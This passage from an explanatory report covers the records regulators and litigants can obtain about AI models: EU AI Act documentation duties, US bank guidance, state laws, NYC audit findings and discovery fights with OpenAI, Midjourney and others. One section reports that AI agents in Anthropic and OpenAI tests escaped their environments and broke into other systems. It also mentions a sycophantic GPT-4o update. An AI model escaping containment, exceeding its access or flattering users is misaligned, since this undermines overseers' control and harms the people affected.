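These demonstrations used models thousands of times smaller than today's largest, although version 15, with about 125 million weights, is not much larger than the model in the exact-replay experiment. As deterministic training becomes more common, exact replay should become practical for more developers who are willing to open their records. But even a perfect proof would establish only that version 15 was trained on the supplier's file, including its 200 false entries.

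### Adoption and cost

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how teams put responsible-AI principles into practice in deployed systems. They found that research on lineage has moved from editable logs towards records linked by hashes. Many of the studies only propose a design or build a prototype, and fewer test one over a long period in a working company. Choosing the studies also took considerable judgement, since two reviewers who read the full papers initially had an agreement score of only 0.28 on which to include, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

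Two studies in the review provide the best evidence on everyday practice. Zampetti and colleagues examined 53,925 open-source code repositories and found that developers were much more likely to adopt lightweight experiment tracking than tools for managing workflows or checking models after release. Foalem and colleagues looked at 85 machine-learning projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Even these developers mostly logged training scores and settings, and rarely logged fairness measures or results for particular groups.

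The second finding is more worrying for an investigator, because these projects had already chosen tools for examining such problems. A similar team could protect its whole log with a hash chain and still not have recorded approval rates by age. Neither study counted how many projects sign their models, and private companies may behave differently from open-source developers.

The review attributes slow adoption to tools that require teams to restructure their pipelines, to incompatible infrastructure, and to uncertainty about who is responsible for the work. It gives no cost figures and calls for long-term studies of maintenance costs. Signing takes little computing time. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model takes less than two and a half minutes. Proof-of-learning requires far more resources because the developer has to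 store checkpoints from throughout training.

One design in the review, by Butt, Iqbal and Arshad, addresses missing records by blocking a release until the required evidence is in place. With this design, if the lender had required an age test, its software would have blocked the release of version 15 without one. The block would have been harder to ignore than a policy document, but someone would still have had to add the age test to the required evidence.

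## What the law requires developers to keep, and what regulators can demand

So far, the lender has chosen which records to keep and for how long. The law can restrict that choice by requiring a company to create certain records and keep them for a set period. It can also let a regulator demand whatever records exist. An investigator needs both kinds of rule, because a regulator can't obtain a log that the company has already legally deleted.

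### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, policing and assessing creditworthiness, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops or commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. If the lender operated in the EU, it would be the provider of version 15.

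A provider must write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. Many of the listed items are ones the investigator has been looking for.

| What the documentation must contain | What it could show about version 15 |
|---|---|
| The system's version and its relation to earlier ones | It replaced version 14 |
| Pre-trained systems from other companies, and how the provider changed them | The team fine-tuned "roberta-base" |
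| Where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned them | The supplier's repayment file |
| The main design choices, with reasons and assumptions | Why the team added loan officers' notes |
| Accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends to use the system | Possibly the results by age |
| Test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | The May 27 age test and who signed for it |

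The list comes close to covering the reasons for a release, but it would not require the lender to record the analyst's request for two more weeks, the advertising deadline or the option of keeping version 14. It does require the provider to describe its risk management, which involves judging whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and to include a signed declaration that the system complies with the Act. The investigator would therefore find the signed declaration and a claim that the risks were acceptable.

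The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to *Article 18*, a page in the online copy of the Act published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The same period applies to the quality management documents, which set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Article 18 does not require the provider to keep the training data.

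*Article 74*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, still gives national authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets. They can obtain source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found that tests based on the data and documentation are not enough. For a lender, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. If the lender had kept only the address of the supplier's file, the supervisor would receive the corrected version.

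The authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential. A public body that enforces anti-discrimination law can request documents through these authorities, but the Act gives the refused applicant no similar access. Some injured people can separately seek access through the courts under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

Operating logs have a much shorter minimum retention period than the documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system.

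With a six-month minimum, the lender would have to keep the June 11 log entry until December 11, so the entry should still exist when the regulator asks its question in October. If an applicant first complained the following January, the lender might already have deleted the entry, although the technical documentation would be kept until 2036. The Act also leaves the contents of the log fairly open, so a provider might argue that an entry naming only the "production" alias was sufficient.

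Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against older borrowers could qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. This would stop the lender from overwriting version 15 with a corrected model without telling them while it looked into the refusals.

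None of these rules would have bound the lender when it released version 15 in June 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and came into force on July 27, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which reproduces the official text). The sensitive uses include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules on incidents and inspections formally took effect in August 2026, but they have little to apply to until the rules that define a high-risk system do too.

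Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. If the lender kept version 15 unchanged, it might never have to produce the technical documentation. It could also argue that retraining the same design on new applications was not a significant change, because the amending regulation does not define the term.

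### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Since August 2025, separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Providers must generally document how they designed, trained and tested a model. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also document their evaluations in more detail and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems, doesn't cover reports to the AI Office about these models, so a company can't rely on it for both reporting duties.

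A voluntary code of practice makes the documentation duties more specific. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the duties of all providers, and a safety chapter covers the additional duties for systemic-risk models. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

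The safety chapter also comes closer than the rules for high-risk systems to requiring a company to explain why it released a model. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company sends the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model. The report must justify accepting the remaining risks and describe how the company decided to release the model, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update contained some of this information, but OpenAI wrote it after the launch had gone wrong.

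The commitment covers only very large-scale dangers, such as help with building biological weapons. OpenAI's reasons for launching the GPT-4o update might not have appeared in such a report unless the company had treated flattery as a systemic risk. The code also binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission go beyond the reports and request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Providers risk a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission's *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model, with outside experts and access to source code if necessary. Since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has also been able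 to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers can also help a national regulator. In the invented financial-advice case, the regulator had only transcripts and the name of another company's model. *Art 75* of the Act lets a regulator ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying general-purpose model. The office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. The regulator could use this to connect the firm's logs to the model's training, provided the model's developer had kept the records.

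The July amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The office can order a company to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance. During an inspection, its officials can copy records, question staff and record the answers. If a company refuses, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

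An order to retain documents could stop a company from deleting records after a short retention period, but only from the day the company receives it. Many financial institutions' systems fall outside this part of the office's authority, so the lender would probably deal with its national supervisor instead.

### American guidance for banks

If the lender were an American bank, its supervisor would have expected it to follow guidance on model risk, the danger that a bad or misused model will cause losses. The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was the standard text for fifteen years. It called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model," such as investigators, "can understand" how the model works, its limits and its main assumptions.

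On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has a two-sentence paragraph on documentation. The first sentence is "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management." The second says that documentation can help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. If the lender had followed that suggestion, the investigator might have found the analyst's request for more time and the manager's waiver in one place.

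| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the documentation | Enough for someone new to the model | "Adequate" |
| Reasons for choosing a model | Decision makers should record the information that led to the choice | Validation should document key modelling choices, but the guidance has no separate item on the decision to use the model |
| Inventory of models | Purpose, restrictions, policy exceptions, responsible people and validation dates | Enough information to understand the risks |
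| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Retention period | None | None |

The new guidance also has less force. It contains no "enforceable standards", and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A regulator can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but it described what banks should do in much more detail, and examiners could compare a bank's practices with it.

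Version 15 would probably fall within the new guidance if the lender were a large bank because, although the team built it from a language model, it produces a score and doesn't generate text or take actions. The bank chatbot that steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage would fall outside the guidance. A bank should still use its general risk-management practices to decide on controls for such a system, but SR 26-2 doesn't list which records to keep.

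The regulators' argument for flexibility is reasonable, since a bank may have hundreds of models and a minor forecasting tool doesn't need the same file as a model that decides who gets a mortgage. SR 26-2 recommends more rigorous oversight for important models, and the regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. But the new text gives investigators much less help in determining which documents a bank should have for an important model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC said that the regulators planned to request information on how banks use AI.

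Consumer-credit law requires lenders to keep some of the missing material. Regulation B, a federal rule against discrimination in lending, generally requires them to keep an application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That would include the June 11 application and probably the score. The rule doesn't require the lender to keep the training log or the lender's reasons for approving version 15.

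### State laws on frontier models and hiring tools

American states have passed their own laws for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company reviews those assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model. The company must also publish a summary of the risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model.

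Under SB 53, a company can redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information from these documents, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An investigator can learn from the framework how the company was supposed to decide, then ask for evidence that it followed the procedure. The law doesn't require a public record of who approved a particular release or who objected.

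New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline could matter when evidence disappears quickly, though reporting an incident does not by itself preserve the logs.

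Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If the auditors keep copies of the records they examine, an investigator can compare those copies with the developer's own records. An annual audit could miss a model that the developer released and withdrew within a few weeks, unless the auditors asked for every release since their last visit.

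These state laws apply to a small number of developers and address very serious harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unfair loan refusals would not normally meet that definition, and the lender is not a frontier developer.

California has a more useful retention rule, which applies to ordinary employers. Since October 2025, the state's civil-rights regulations have required them to keep data from automated decision systems, along with applications and selection criteria, for four years. If a company used a model like version 15 to rank job applicants, the investigator could check the model's scores long after the EU's six-month minimum had passed. The employer would have to keep its selection criteria but wouldn't necessarily have to explain why it chose them.

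### What happened when researchers checked New York City's disclosure law

People may be unable to find records even when the law requires their publication. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The law requires an annual independent bias audit, a public summary of the results and a notice to candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

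The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an impact ratio. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look further, although the city's law does not forbid such a ratio. Version 15 approved 62% of applicants over sixty and 79% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.78. Even if version 15 had been a hiring tool, an audit under this law would not have revealed that gap, because the law does not require auditors to compare age groups.

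For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the required documents between October 24 and November 9, 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
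| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. A company has to publish an audit only if it gives the tool's score enough weight, so two companies can use the same tool and have different obligations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no report and can't tell whether there should have been one. The study mainly sampled employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not represent the whole city.

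The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Before the students began their search, one employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

An employer may have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. *Null Compliance* calculates that the theoretical maximum penalty for breaking the city's law is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A law that requires publication can therefore lead companies to hide the results an investigator most needs. Keeping a confidential copy for a regulator would reduce that incentive, although a court might still be able to obtain it.

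The city's enforcement was also weak. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and the law gave it no power to demand documents on its own initiative. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department promised more active enforcement.

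The two checks point to different problems. The students lacked the information to tell who was breaking the law, while the department missed possible violations that other officials found among companies it had already examined. The EU AI Act deals with the first problem better. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules despite its sensitive purpose must document why and show that assessment to the authorities on request, so an investigator can challenge its reasoning.

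### Preservation orders and document demands in use

Regulators can sometimes obtain records without a new AI law. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year, Reuters reported. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and extended an earlier order about X's algorithms.

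The order covered much more than a model registry would contain. For instance, emails about whether to restrict Grok's image tools would count as internal documents, and they could show who objected and why the company went ahead.

The Commission has also questioned Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. By mid-October it had reportedly asked how the companies contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

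Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A broader exemption covers research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. The companies could say that these were laboratory tests that went wrong. The Commission could reply that the tests were no longer confined to a laboratory once the agents reached other organisations' systems. An exemption for work before release would also be harder to apply if a tested model was already on sale.

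The dispute matters to anyone asking what a developer knew before a release, because most of the evidence comes from tests of this kind. If the exemption applies broadly, a company could refuse to hand over the log of a failed containment test by saying the test was research. With a narrower exemption, there is a reasonable concern that developers might run fewer difficult tests, or disclose fewer accidents, if each one could lead to an investigation. Requiring companies to keep the logs would not by itself discourage testing much, but it is harder to decide when a regulator may read them.

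In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Such an investigation can compare a company's public safety claims with its internal test results, as the investigator did with the lender's model card and evaluation log.

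Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Testimony can reveal reasons that nobody wrote down, but the FTC would still need records to check it against, as the NTSB did in the Uber case.

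## Obtaining the records through a lawsuit

The June 11 applicant lacks a regulator's powers but can sue the lender. In the United States, a lawsuit that survives an early request to dismiss it normally moves to discovery, the stage in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. Much of the evidence on how discovery works for AI models comes from copyright cases, because publishers and film studios can afford to fight over training data for years. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that The New York Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. A refused borrower would usually need a lawyer willing to work for a share of any award.

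### The steps of discovery

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant records and suspend its routine deletion of them, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Suppose the lender deletes its serving logs after 30 days. If the applicant's lawyer sends a letter on July 1 threatening to sue, the lender has to stop the deletion, and the June 11 entry survives. If the letter arrives on August 1, the entry has been gone for three weeks, and the lender has probably not broken any discovery rule.

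The applicant can then request documents, send written questions that the lender must answer under oath, and question witnesses in depositions. The answers can depend on how a request is worded. Artists suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator, asked the company to describe in detail how it trains its models. Midjourney gave only a general description of the filters it had used to choose training images. In *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025), a joint letter to the judge, the artists asked for each filter's name, its cut-offs, and the datasets and model versions it applied to. Midjourney answered that the original question did not contain the word "filter".

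Midjourney also said it had already handed over documents listing the filters by name and version number, and the artists quoted from them in *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. The documents separate the filters for pretraining Midjourney's fifth model from those for fine-tuning it, so they are a rare public example of something close to a lineage record appearing in a lawsuit.

*Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), by Minerva26, a company that tracks discovery rulings, advises lawyers to ask for AI records by their specific names because requests for general categories won't reach them. This is harder for an outsider, such as the June 11 applicant's lawyer, who may not know that the lender has an evaluation log, let alone that it contains a test broken down by age.

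A request must also be relevant to a claim or defence, and proportionate. Judges weigh the cost of producing the records against the amount at stake, the importance of the evidence and each side's access to it. The applicant would probably get the May 27 age test, but not every checkpoint of every model the lender has trained. In the film studios' suit against Midjourney, the judge set a similar limit on requests for the studios' own records. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) explains that the studios had to produce documents about training image and video generators for consumers, but not about other generative tools.

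Records held by outsiders are harder to get. The applicant could send a subpoena to the data supplier or to the maker of "roberta-base", but a judge may decline to enforce it. In September 2026, a judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic supply evidence for three lawsuits against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

Companies often agree to hand over sensitive records only under a protective order, which limits who can see the records and how they can be used. PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026) reports that Fox, which supplies Meta with multimedia content for AI training, asked to keep the contract from the authors and publishers suing Meta. Fox also asked the court to make them destroy unredacted copies that Meta had produced by mistake. Protective orders can also prevent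 one claimant's lawyer from showing the evidence to the next person harmed by the same model.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so the lender couldn't hide Okafor's approval by copying a lawyer on the email. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a judge rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims over most of the Slack messages and emails that authors and news publishers had requested, because those communications weren't legal advice. A related rule protects material that a party prepares for the lawsuit.

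Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic evidence, a form of spoliation. It applies only if a company had a duty to keep the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. The penalty then depends on what the judge finds:

| Finding | What the judge can do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion |
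| The company meant to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company |

The rule doesn't punish a company for failing to create a record. If nobody at the lender wrote down why Okafor approved version 15, the lender hasn't lost a record, and the applicant can only question Okafor under oath.

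### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a website that offers them free. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both in mid-2022. Authors later sued and wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. If OpenAI had been trying to hide the piracy, that would suggest it knew it was breaking the law. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, far more than for an innocent mistake.

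OpenAI's explanation changed several times. Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a ruling by the district judge in charge of the case, gives the sequence:

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | It deleted the datasets because it no longer used them |
| January 2025 | Lawyers took part in the decision, and its witness would not answer further questions about it |
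| April and May 2025 | The reasons are privileged, but the authors may ask about non-use |
| June 2025 | It withdraws the 2024 statements and replaces them with versions that leave out non-use |
| July 2025 | It does not believe that there are any non-privileged reasons |

On November 24, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege. She found that OpenAI had disclosed a reason for the deletion and later treated it as privileged, had made a "moving target" of its claims, and had put its good faith in question by denying wilful infringement. She ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' written communications about the reasons for the deletion, along with internal references to LibGen that it had withheld (New York Daily News, 2025). Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* reports that the in-house lawyers also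 had to give depositions.

OpenAI objected. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Stein said that the messages might be privileged but that OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). On February 6 he set the November order aside.

Stein reasoned that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up privilege by mentioning it. He called some of the company's later wording "inartful" and said its lawyers had been wrong to stop a witness from answering a question about non-privileged facts. But OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over the legal advice itself. He also held that a company can deny wilful infringement without claiming that it believed its actions were lawful. OpenAI had promised not to make that claim at trial, so it kept the messages secret but gave up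 a possible defence. Both judges rejected the argument that the privilege should be lifted because the messages had furthered a crime.

The authors still learned that OpenAI deleted the datasets, roughly when, and who took part in the decision. OpenAI recovered versions of both datasets and handed them over, though the authors say these are incomplete. A content hash of each original could have settled whether the recovered versions were complete. The authors do not have the legal advice about the deletion, which may be the best evidence of why it happened.

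The same division could apply to a release decision. Suppose the lender's manager had asked a company lawyer whether it was safe to waive the ten-point rule for version 15. The applicant could obtain the waiver, its date and the manager's name, but not the question or the lawyer's answer. If the applicant could obtain those too, the manager might not ask a lawyer.

Keeping data can create legal trouble, as can deleting it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases, pointed out that another judge had faulted Anthropic for permanently storing pirated books, while Wang's order treated OpenAI's deletion as possible evidence of wilful infringement.

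The deletion would be hard to penalise under Rule 37(e). OpenAI deleted the datasets before any of the lawsuits, so the authors would have to show that in mid-2022 it already expected to be sued. The recovered copies may also count as replacements. In September 2026, the authors asked the court to rule without a trial that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyrights, according to the Authors Guild (2026). OpenAI asked for judgment in its own favour the same day.

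### The orders on ChatGPT's logs

News organisations in the same litigation wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often it had reproduced their articles. In January 2025, the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to keep all of them and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. But in May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. Judge Stein left the order in place in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

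According to Minerva26, the news organisations asked for 120 million logs but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample for the news organisations' work and produce only the matches. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein agreed in January 2026. Even logs without any news articles were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

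OpenAI had produced the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, around a thousand per conversation. The magistrate judge called it unusable, and the company supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The same order covered parts of the personal journal of OpenAI's president. Investigators may learn more about why executives made a decision from a journal like this than from any model registry.

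In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after The New York Times sued in December 2023, and that it continued to delete conversations after the May 2025 order. They say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the sample's 20 million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI replied in August that the motion mischaracterised events and treated routine discovery practices as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

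The accusation about OpenAI's internal tests is closest to the lender's case. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The News Plaintiffs allege that it had already searched for their work, in a project called Giraffe. They first saw the name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. They say they did not learn what OpenAI could do until April 2026, when a company witness gave a second deposition, six weeks after the deadline for gathering evidence. If they are right, two years of discovery were not enough to get a straight answer about tests the company had run on its own data and models.

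### How companies hand over training data

OpenAI at first let the news organisations inspect its training data only on laptops in a room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI's engineers later erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. This kind of inspection keeps the data secure but lets the company control the conditions of the search.

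Midjourney has agreed to give the film studios much more. On September 29, 2026, a judge approved an agreement covering versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) lists Midjourney's obligations:

- identify every place where it stores the image and video datasets used in training, and confirm in writing that these hold all of the data
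- copy everything, including captions and metadata, to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts
- provide a manifest, a list of what it has handed over
- have a named person declare under penalty of perjury that it left nothing out, and make that person available for a deposition

The last item addresses a weakness of hash chains and signatures, which can't show that a record is missing. A sworn declaration can't prove that either, but the named person who makes it faces punishment for lying. Even so, Midjourney can copy only what it still has. The agreement is about datasets, so the studios won't learn from it who chose the datasets or why.

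The studios and Midjourney also agreed on how to sample the images that subscribers generate. For each character or group of characters, Midjourney uses keywords to find the relevant requests, which it calls jobs, and produces 385 of them. The number comes from the usual formula for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, rounded up to 385

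Midjourney computes a hash of each job's identifier, sorts the hashes and takes the 385 lowest. This is effectively a random draw, but the studios can repeat it because Midjourney must also give them the identifier and hash of every job the keywords found. Minerva26 argues that a small sample the other side can verify may be worth more than a large one it can't.

This method would work well for checking how often version 15 refused older applicants, because refusals were common, but it works badly for rare harms. If one chatbot answer in 1,000 were dangerous, a sample of 385 answers would have a 68% chance of containing none.

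In September 2025, the magistrate judge in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic gave the company three days to produce the raw text, extracted text and metadata of two datasets of pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). But she put off the publishers' request for all documents about Anthropic's consideration or use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, until another judge had decided whether they could add claims about it. A claimant who wants to know why a company made a choice therefore needs a legal claim that makes the reason relevant.

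A company's own list of its training data may not convince a judge. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reported that the judge told Meta's lawyer the chance it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A single monthly magazine would have published 204 issues in that time. The judge's doubt only justifies further questions, which lawyers could answer much better with a complete set of dataset versions than with the company's list.

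### Injury and discrimination cases

People suing over an injury or discrimination have to ask why the product behaved as it did and what the company knew. Their questions are closer to the investigator's than those of copyright claimants, who mostly ask what went into a model.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the most important record, the car's crash data, was missing for years. In April 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the car had sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said it couldn't find the data. The claimants' expert then recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla located the file on its servers. Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had deliberately hidden anything.

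In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The recovered file, like a serving log, recorded what the car had detected and done. It could not show why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on that kind of road, so the claimants needed testimony and other documents.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest of these cases to the lender's. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by age, race and disability. Workday denies this. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let applicants over 40 bring the age claim together. In July she ordered Workday to identify the customers that had turned on certain AI features. A rejected applicant needs that list to find out whether the software scored them, though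 it contains far less information than a model registry. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families allege that the insurer used it to override doctors and end payments too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. According to the complaint, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The families would need the insurer's records to learn whether the 99,800 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong.

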